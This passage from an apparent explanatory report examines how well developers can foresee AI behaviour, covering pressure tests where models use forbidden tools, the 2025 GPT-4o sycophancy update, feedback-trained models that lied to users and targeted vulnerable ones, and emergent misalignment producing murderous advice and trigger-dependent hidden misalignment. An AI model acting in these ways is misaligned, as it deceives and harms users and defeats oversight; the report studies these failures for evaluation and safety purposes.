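The safe tool, however, never works. Each time the model calls it, the system returns an error and explains that the model did nothing wrong. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. Then come up to twelve messages of increasing urgency, with senders who rise from automated notifications to senior executives. Each series applies one of six kinds of pressure:

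- an approaching deadline
- financial losses
- shrinking resources, such as memory and processing power
- threats to shut down or replace the model
- offers of more power and influence
- hints that nobody is checking what it does

Combining 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tests. A model fails a test if it uses the forbidden tool at any point. Sehwag and colleagues ran each of twelve models three times, and the table gives failure rates for seven of them.

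| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

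The paper's discussion mentions o3's 2.2% and a rise to 59.3% in the same sentence, but the 59.3% is o4-mini's. All of these models are now old, so the results are more useful for showing how the method works than for judging current systems.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash look almost as safe as o3 without pressure, but do far worse under pressure. A developer who tested only without pressure would have ranked these models wrongly. For the last column of the table, Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, for example changing "force privilege escalation for log access" to "enable direct log access mode". The tool's function and the warnings stayed the same, but o4-mini's failure rate almost quadrupled.

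Some of the rise under pressure may come from having more chances to fail. A full test has thirteen rounds, one without pressure and twelve with it. If GPT-4o had an independent 4.7% chance of failing each round, it would fail 46.5% of tests, almost exactly its actual 46.1%. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, but its actual rate was 77.8%, so pressure must have had a large effect on that model. The rounds aren't really independent, since a model that has refused once may well refuse again. o3 also shows signs of a pressure effect, with 20% of its failures occurring before any pressure and 35% in the round after the first message. But the headline rates combine the effects of pressure and repetition, and a series of equally frequent neutral messages would help separate them.

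Sehwag and colleagues also compared failure rates with each model's score on LMArena, a widely used ranking of general capability. The correlation was only about 0.10, and they conclude that capability and propensity are largely decoupled. But with twelve models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, which rules out only a strong relationship. More persuasively, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored very well on LMArena, yet one failed more than six times as often as the other. A developer therefore can't substitute a capability score for a propensity test.

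### Artificial scenarios

Many propensity tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that the answers don't show how an AI agent will behave in deployment. Good evidence supports this objection. When Sehwag and colleagues asked their models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, more than 99% of the answers were no. Under pressure, the models used those tools in 10.5% to 79.0% of tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar gap between what models report about themselves and what they do. The objection also applies to the multiple-choice items in the October battery, which are mostly hypothetical choices.

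Recording actions avoids that problem, but the scenarios are unlike most real jobs. The safe tool always fails, and management sends a dozen increasingly desperate emails. Sehwag and colleagues had 54 reviewers, many with degrees in chemistry, biology or computer science, check whether the scenarios were realistic and coherent, and removed those flagged as incoherent. They also describe the benchmark as a stress test. They distinguish its messages from jailbreaks because the messages are fixed in advance and imitate ordinary pressures at work, rather than being adapted to get past a model's defences. They accept that simulated tools and fixed messages are limitations.

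This is a reasonable defence of a stress test, which can show that a behaviour is possible and which models show it under the least pressure. But the 10.5% figure alone doesn't forecast o3's rate in use, because a developer would also need to know how often users put the model under that kind of pressure.

Testers can measure how a test's artificiality affects its results by running the same model through a standard test and a more realistic version of it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) does this for four models, comparing their scores on 22 kinds of misaligned behaviour.

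### Unreliable judges

PropensityBench uses a log of tool calls to determine whether the model failed. Flattery leaves no such record, so the result depends on the model or person judging the response. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge model repeated its own verdict about 86% of the time, while different judge models agreed with each other about 76% of the time. The choice of judge may distort a result more than random variation does, and rerunning the same judge won't reveal this. The paper also cites earlier studies in which human raters agreed 81% and 66% of the time.

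With a specific rubric, an automated judge can label replies about as well as people can. In a check of only 90 replies, the judge used in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%.

Automated judges seem to be weakest on the traits that matter most for dependence. In the study of 25 models, the correlation between human and automated ratings of individual replies ranged from 0.60 for guardedness down to 0.14 for deference, the listed trait closest to sycophancy. Averaging over each model's replies improved agreement considerably for the other traits, but agreement on deference remained poor. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly concludes that judges are better suited to clear surface signals than to behaviour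 that depends on context, and that adding more judges doesn't guarantee a reliable result. A developer measuring flattery should therefore have people check a good sample of the labels before relying on the rate.

When a judge scores replies from 0 to 100, the measured rate of bad replies also depends on the cut-off researchers choose for a bad score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a rate reported at a single cut-off can mix real differences between models with the researchers' own choices. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), moving the cut-off from 50 to 90 changed the absolute rates but not the trends from before to after further training. A finding that an update flatters more than its predecessor is therefore likely to be more reliable than a finding that it flatters in 3% of conversations, provided that the same judge scores both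 models.

### Results that shift with wording

Renaming the tool changed o4-mini's failure rate under pressure by 43.5 percentage points, although the standard deviation across the three runs was only 0.4 points. Repeating a test reduces random error but not the effect of the tester's wording. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests that wording affects tendencies more than abilities. System prompts mainly changed how readily models leaned towards one kind of response, and had less effect on how well they told different kinds of request apart.

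Sehwag and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a finding about the models. In their view, a model that avoids a tool only when its name sounds dangerous has learned to react to words rather than consider consequences. That is a fair reply, because wording varies widely among real tools and users. But because wording affects the result, no single wording gives the model's true rate. *Dangerous Propensity Evaluations* recommends varying the framing and combining several methods, including examining the model's internal workings. A developer testing for flattery could report the rate for each type of user and phrasing, and examine the highest rates most closely.

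## Predicting behaviour from training: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can run a propensity test only once a model exists, but it knows something about how the model will behave before then, because it chooses what to reward in training. In April 2025 OpenAI changed these rewards in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout. This is the real release closest to the hypothetical flattering update, and it is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it and journalists later interviewed the staff.

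### How rewards shape behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the two accounts, explains how the company trains an update. Engineers first train a model that has already learned to predict text on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, others reflect whether users like it, and the developer decides how much each signal counts.

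Suppose there are only two signals, quality and user approval, and a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply scores 0.7 on quality and 0.5 on approval. A flattering reply scores 0.5 on quality and 0.9 on approval. If approval carries a share $w$ of the weight and quality carries the rest, the total rewards are

$$R_{\text{candid}} = 0.7(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.7 - 0.2w$$

$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

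The flattering reply scores higher when $0.6w > 0.2$, that is, when approval carries more than a third of the weight. At 30%, the candid reply scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.62. At 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.66 and the candid one 0.62. This can happen without anyone wanting flattery, because an engineer who raises the weight from 30% to 40% may think of it as listening to users a little more.

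The weights determine which reply training favours, but not how often the finished model will give it. A common form of reinforcement learning penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, then in theory it ends up with

$$\frac{P(\text{flattering})}{P(\text{candid})} = e^{(R_{\text{flattering}} - R_{\text{candid}})/\beta}$$

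where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With approval at 40% of the weight, the gap in reward is 0.04. A strong penalty ($\beta = 0.2$) gives a model that flatters 55% of the time, and a weak one ($\beta = 0.02$) gives a model that flatters 88% of the time. Someone who knew only the weights could predict more flattery, but couldn't tell a slight change from a drastic one.

### What researchers had found by then

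Ajeya Cotra raised the problem of sycophancy in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In 2022 Perez and colleagues demonstrated it with multiple-choice questions in which users first introduced themselves and their views, for instance on politics or philosophy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) built on both in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and asked whether commercial assistants were also sycophantic in free-form answers.

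*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks. When users said they liked or had written a poem, an argument or a maths solution, the assistants praised it more than when users gave no opinion. When users challenged a correct answer, the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants frequently repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked. Since models from three companies behaved alike, the cause was probably something common to their training.

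All five models had learned partly from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that people would prefer a reply by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful replies.

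Developers use such comparisons to train a preference model, which then scores replies during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, each with replies that either agreed persuasively or corrected the user. The model scored agreement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45% of the time.

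The same paper also contains contrary evidence. Reinforcement learning for Claude 2 increased two forms of sycophancy, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of several replies, repeated mistakes and biased answers declined. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. A fair reader in 2023 could conclude that rewarding human approval tends to encourage sycophancy, but not that it always does.

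Newer work, which was not available in 2025, strengthens the link with training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 open models at different stages of training. The base models largely did not drop a correct answer when a user objected, but the models that had gone through later training all showed this behaviour.

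The research closest to OpenAI's situation appeared in November 2024, five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer trains directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They noted that companies had good commercial reasons to do so, since the ratings are free and reflect what keeps customers happy.

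The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts in four settings. In one, a user wanted support for a harmful plan, such as returning to drugs. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. The simulated users rated the replies, the researchers trained the model on the ratings, and the cycle repeated.

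Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use and violence in the first setting and lying about successful bookings in the second. Other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, did the same. The researchers then changed the therapy-like setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice.

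Standard tests mostly missed the harmful behaviour. Scores on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues often didn't change, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved some test scores. Filtering out bad conversations helped more, though in the booking setting the model switched from lying to talking users out of their trips. Williams and colleagues concluded that developers should inspect replies to the kinds of prompt used in training. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the prompts.

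The researchers acknowledged that their simulated users did not represent real ones in every setting, and some of the feedback was plainly artificial. But they had identified a training signal, explained why companies would want it, and shown how it could change a model.

### Four checks and a launch

By April 2025, OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o for nearly a year. Engineers typically tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one model. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of its data, among others, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account, was surprised that the company had apparently never used the ratings this way before. If that is right, OpenAI had no track record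 with the signal to rely on.

OpenAI then put the combined model through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it looked at | What happened in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers found its behaviour slightly off |
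| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No test covered sycophancy |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of real users | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but this research was not part of its release process. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for whether a model followed it.

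OpenAI gave good quantitative results more weight than its testers' unease and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to soften the behaviour, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI, the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

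The A/B result deserves less weight than OpenAI gave it. In the toy case, users give the flattering reply 0.9 for approval and the candid one 0.5. A more flattering update will therefore do well on a test that counts approval, just as a more useful one will. Once approval was part of the training reward, OpenAI should have expected a good score with users in either case. The experts' unease was vaguer, but they were judging something other than their own enjoyment.

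### Reported warnings inside OpenAI

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, who gave details missing from the company's own account. Four said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language.

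Three employees also said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, though both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, testers had named the problem rather than only feeling that something was off, and the people who approved the launch had a much clearer warning available than OpenAI's account suggests.

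The investigation also reports that an earlier sign came in March 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked staff to look into it. The emails concerned versions before HH, probably including the March update, which employees called GG and which OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH. Altman later described the last couple of updates, including GG, as too sycophantic. Comparing an update with its predecessor can show that flattery has increased, but not whether the predecessor was acceptable.

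### Predictable in kind, not in strength

OpenAI arguably should have seen the problem coming. The company added a reward for pleasing users, published research had linked such rewards to sycophancy, and the updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI writes that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies. But the problem may instead have come from an interaction that nobody could have predicted. Each change had looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI's early assessment was that they caused the sycophancy only in combination, by weakening the main reward signal that had limited it.

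To see how such an interaction could work in the toy case, suppose approval starts at 20% of the weight. One change raises that share to 30%. Another gives the model a memory of earlier conversations, which makes its flattery more personal and raises the approval score of a flattering reply from 0.9 to 1.0.

| Changes made | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.58 | Candour |
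| More weight on approval | 0.64 | 0.62 | Candour |
| Memory | 0.66 | 0.60 | Candour |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.65 | Flattery |

An engineer who tests each change separately will find that candour still wins. (OpenAI did see memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.)

The two readings are compatible because the first is about the kind of behaviour and the second is about its strength. The kind was predictable, but OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't even announce it in advance. Explanations also differed afterwards. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who investigated found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer who pointed to unintended effects of the system message at launch. If people with full access to the training records could still emphasise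 different causes, it's hard to believe anyone could have calculated the size of the effect beforehand.

The difficulty of calculating the size of the effect is a weak defence of the release, because OpenAI had the combined model and could measure it. Testing the model on a few hundred conversations about flawed business plans and impulsive decisions would have taken little work compared with the rest of the testing. Public tests for sycophancy had existed since 2022, when Anthropic developed one. The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that an existing test might have missed the problem, but the models in those experiments mostly misbehaved in particular situations. Ordinary users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend, so a test built around personal advice would probably have found it too.

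### Allowing for hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This bias could affect anyone judging the wrongful-death lawsuits that OpenAI now faces. One safeguard is to use only evidence from before 24 April 2025, which excludes OpenAI's own explanations, the study by Yao and colleagues, and a much-quoted remark by Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Krueger told the New York Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her remark was also about training chatbots to keep people coming back, rather than about this update.

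There was plenty of evidence before the April 2025 update that sycophancy was a risk. The studies from 2023 and 2024 had already appeared, the Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, and OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

Williams and colleagues found that models could single out a few vulnerable users and behave well with everybody else, whereas GPT-4o flattered people widely and conspicuously. The research was right about the direction of the problem but wrong, or at least incomplete, about its form. A developer who had prepared only for the published version would have looked mainly for bad behaviour towards a few vulnerable users. If the update also treated some vulnerable users worse than others, averages over a small A/B test would have been a poor way to find out.

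False alarms are harder to assess because OpenAI has not disclosed how often testers thought a model felt off before an update that turned out fine. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If testers felt this way before every update, their unease in April was poor evidence of a problem. Georgetown Law's open questions include what OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the launch and which internal reports recorded it.

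Even with these allowances, the behaviour was foreseeable in the sense defined at the start, which requires a developer to expect the kind of behaviour but not its extent. There is a very strong case that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy. The research and the testers' unease make a weaker case that it should have held the update even without a test, and that case depends a lot on whether the reported Slack discussions took place as described.

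### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's main promise was to treat behaviour (hallucination, deception, reliability and personality) as a possible reason to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts in April could have stopped the update. OpenAI said it would also add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

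Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) that week doubted there was an easy fix, because the problem affects the whole industry and comes from how companies develop and train their models. Sycophancy is also hard to measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that researchers test for it in five main ways, and that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. A model could therefore improve on one of these tests and still seem sycophantic to users.

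OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update released on 3 October, which the company had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% in conversations that test for unhealthy emotional dependence, and from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

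OpenAI points out that these figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because it built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. The August model was therefore bound to score poorly, and the comparison may exaggerate the improvement. The August scores are also retrospective, because OpenAI released that model before these tests existed, more than three months after the GPT-4o episode.

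Commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI's newest system cards, its reports on model safety, contain more demanding tests of reliance. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, OpenAI simulated long conversations with users who try to draw out bad replies, and checked every message from the model instead of only the last. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, and on a separate test of emotional reliance among users under 18. Two cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), have sections on the same kind of simulated conversation.

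The score for the simulated conversations is the share of messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, which can understate the risk of a violation over a whole conversation. If 98% of messages complied and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 33% chance of containing at least one violation.

Sycophancy is much less visible in these cards. It has no heading in the Astra card's chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment, though OpenAI may well test for it. A reliance test doesn't replace a sycophancy test, because it looks for replies that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment, and a model can praise a bad business plan effusively without breaking those rules. The cards' capability assessments have kept the same structure. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, assesses the same three tracked categories as the 2025 framework.

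Outside evidence supports some of the reported progress. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published a test of 77 versions of AI models from several developers, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in a mental health crisis. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes struggled when the signs were less clear, for example when a user asked for a story or a roleplay about suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most tests in this area have concentrated on emergencies. The company developed its public benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts to also cover everyday conversations, such as those about stress or a difficult relationship.

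## When training produces behaviour that experts did not expect

OpenAI could have predicted the flattery in its April 2025 update. But in February 2025, other researchers published an experiment in which training GPT-4o on a narrow task produced behaviour that surprised even specialists. The experiment is the best evidence that developers sometimes can't foresee what training will do.

### Insecure code and its side effects

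Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, found the effect by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they had been studying how well models can describe their own tendencies. They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, by training the finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. None of the examples labelled the code as insecure.

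The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. It also rated its own alignment with human values at 40 out of 100, which led the researchers to ask it about other subjects. It refused to give a recipe for napalm but gave alarming answers to harmless questions. When a researcher asked for its wish, its answer was to kill humans who were dangerous to it. It suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to someone who had had enough of her husband. It gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a small selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

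Their controls ruled out some simple explanations. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers, so the questions alone did not cause them. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions, so the cause was not just a loss of safety training. In another version of the experiment, users said they wanted insecure code for educational purposes, and the researchers found no broad misalignment. The misalignment seemed to depend on the assistant giving bad code to someone who had not asked for it.

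Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) soon reproduced the effect with another control. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers about code and eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

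### What other researchers expected

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues surveyed other researchers. They mixed their real results into a long list of possible ones and asked how surprising each would be. In a statement quoted by Boing Boing (2025), they said respondents found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

This is better evidence than asking people after publication whether they saw it coming, because hindsight is less likely to distort the answers. However, the statement gives an overall verdict without the number of respondents or their ratings, so a minority may have expected the result. Respondents also judged outcomes that somebody else had written down. A developer would have had to think of the outcome first, which is harder, so the survey may understate how difficult the effect was to foresee.

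### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable patterns in text. They found the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest was most active on text quoting morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

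Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of similar features in open models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

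Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to their training examples. They therefore dispute the account that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil character, since such a character should appear whatever the subject. They measured the distance between the original model's representations of 822 test prompts and of the examples it would later be trained on. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between this distance and harmfulness after fine-tuning was −0.73. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the effect.

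The correlation is impressive, but it overstates how predictable individual answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer of the model that gave the best result. Their method also ranks prompts after somebody has chosen a dataset known to cause trouble, so it doesn't by itself identify the dangerous dataset.

### Learning to predict the effect

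Predicting which dataset will cause failures is closer to the developer's problem. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* by fine-tuning 17 models on 32 datasets and measuring 16 failures, including sycophancy and deception. A forecaster had to predict, from information available before fine-tuning, whether a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure in a given model.

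Leading AI models did poorly when the researchers simply showed them a sample of the data and asked for a forecast. Their AUROC, the ranking measure used earlier, ranged from 0.48 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

A purpose-built forecaster reached 0.80. It combined four pieces of information:

- how often that failure had appeared in earlier training runs
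- how strongly the data encouraged the failure in question
- how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model already misbehaved in that way

The forecaster had to predict results for unseen datasets and for models more capable than those it had learned from. This resembles a developer's position before training a new model. On a test set in which half the cases went wrong, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Only about 22% of cases went wrong in the original test set, so if the forecaster is equally accurate on good and bad cases, about 39% of its warnings on that set would be correct. That is good enough to decide where to test, but a developer would need more evidence to hold a release. The study also covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and measured failures with multiple-choice questions.

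Other work offers ways to detect or avoid the effect. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the training data was bad, even though their behavioural test still showed 0% misalignment. They also found that training on 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a study of open models, reports that models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned. It recommends stopping training earlier, which prevented the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance.

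### How publication changes what is foreseeable

In January 2025, a developer who fine-tuned a chatbot on sloppy code could honestly have said that there was no reason to expect it to recommend murder. A year later, a developer doing the same could consult a well-known experiment, a replication by OpenAI and several ready-made tests. Emergent misalignment had become foreseeable, even if the training run was identical, because a reasonable developer would by then have known more about the effects of such training.

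The forecaster built by Chen and colleagues bases its predictions almost entirely on how strongly a dataset encourages misbehaviour of any kind. The researchers included this measure because earlier work had shown that narrow flaws can spread. Before that work, someone checking a coding dataset would probably have considered only how it would affect the code a model would write.

Publication matters less when a developer has made the discovery itself. Wang and colleagues found that an internal version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users without prompting, a behaviour they had not known about. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made it worse. OpenAI could foresee a repeat as soon as its staff knew this, whereas other developers had to wait for the paper. (How courts treat published research is a separate question.)

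Researchers are still finding unexpected effects of training. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models can pick up violent tendencies from data produced by other models even when the data never mentions violence. Developers cannot list such effects in advance, but the findings so far are a good reason to run broad tests after any fine-tuning, including questions unrelated to the task. Betley and colleagues exposed the problem by asking a coding model what it wished for, a test that takes almost no effort.

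### Kind, rate and circumstances

A developer may fail to foresee what kind of behaviour training will produce, how often it will occur, or what circumstances will bring it out. Researchers had predicted sycophancy, but nobody had predicted how often GPT-4o would show it. Emergent misalignment was a kind of behaviour they had not expected. Later research has made that general kind familiar, but its rate and the circumstances that bring it out remain difficult to predict.

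The rate varies greatly with the model and the data. Quanta Magazine reports that training on bad medical or financial advice produced malicious answers 40% of the time, compared with 5.9% for insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the rates were 26.8% for medical advice, 34.5% for financial advice and 27.3% for sports advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, whereas all four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) became misaligned on each of three datasets. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports a strong relationship between model size and vulnerability, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds no clear one.

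Small details can also change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this effect turned out to depend largely on differences in the length of the replies. A developer who knows about emergent misalignment can therefore foresee that a flawed dataset might cause it, but has to measure how much misalignment results.

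A single rate of misbehaviour can also hide which behaviours changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways. Some had low overall rates despite a large change in one behaviour. For example, a model might become much more likely to give harmful advice while its other answers stay the same, so the average would barely move.

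The circumstances in which unexpected behaviour appears are the hardest part to find by ordinary testing. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

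They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they added an instruction to format the answer like code, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations did not remove this weakness. Wang and colleagues used secure code for their quick repair, which may work better than conversations, but their test questions lacked the cues that would reveal a hidden problem.

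The new study also changed the interpretation of one of the original controls. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on "educational" insecure code did become misaligned when they told it that a question was for educational purposes. The original control was sensible, but it did not test the model under the conditions that brought out the misalignment.

### What behaviour in tests can't settle

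Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far an AI system's observed behaviour can predict what it will do in an environment where it has not been observed. They assume that the system acts as if guided by a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and chooses the action that this model favours. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the observed environment.

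Many world models may fit the same observations. An observer can rule out an action in a new environment only if, under each of those models, some other action is better. The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called old and new. Developers have watched it choose for ordinary patients, 40% of whom have a certain level of blood pressure. They then consider using it for patients who take a second drug that brings them all to that level.

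The table shows the success rates that two possible systems expect.

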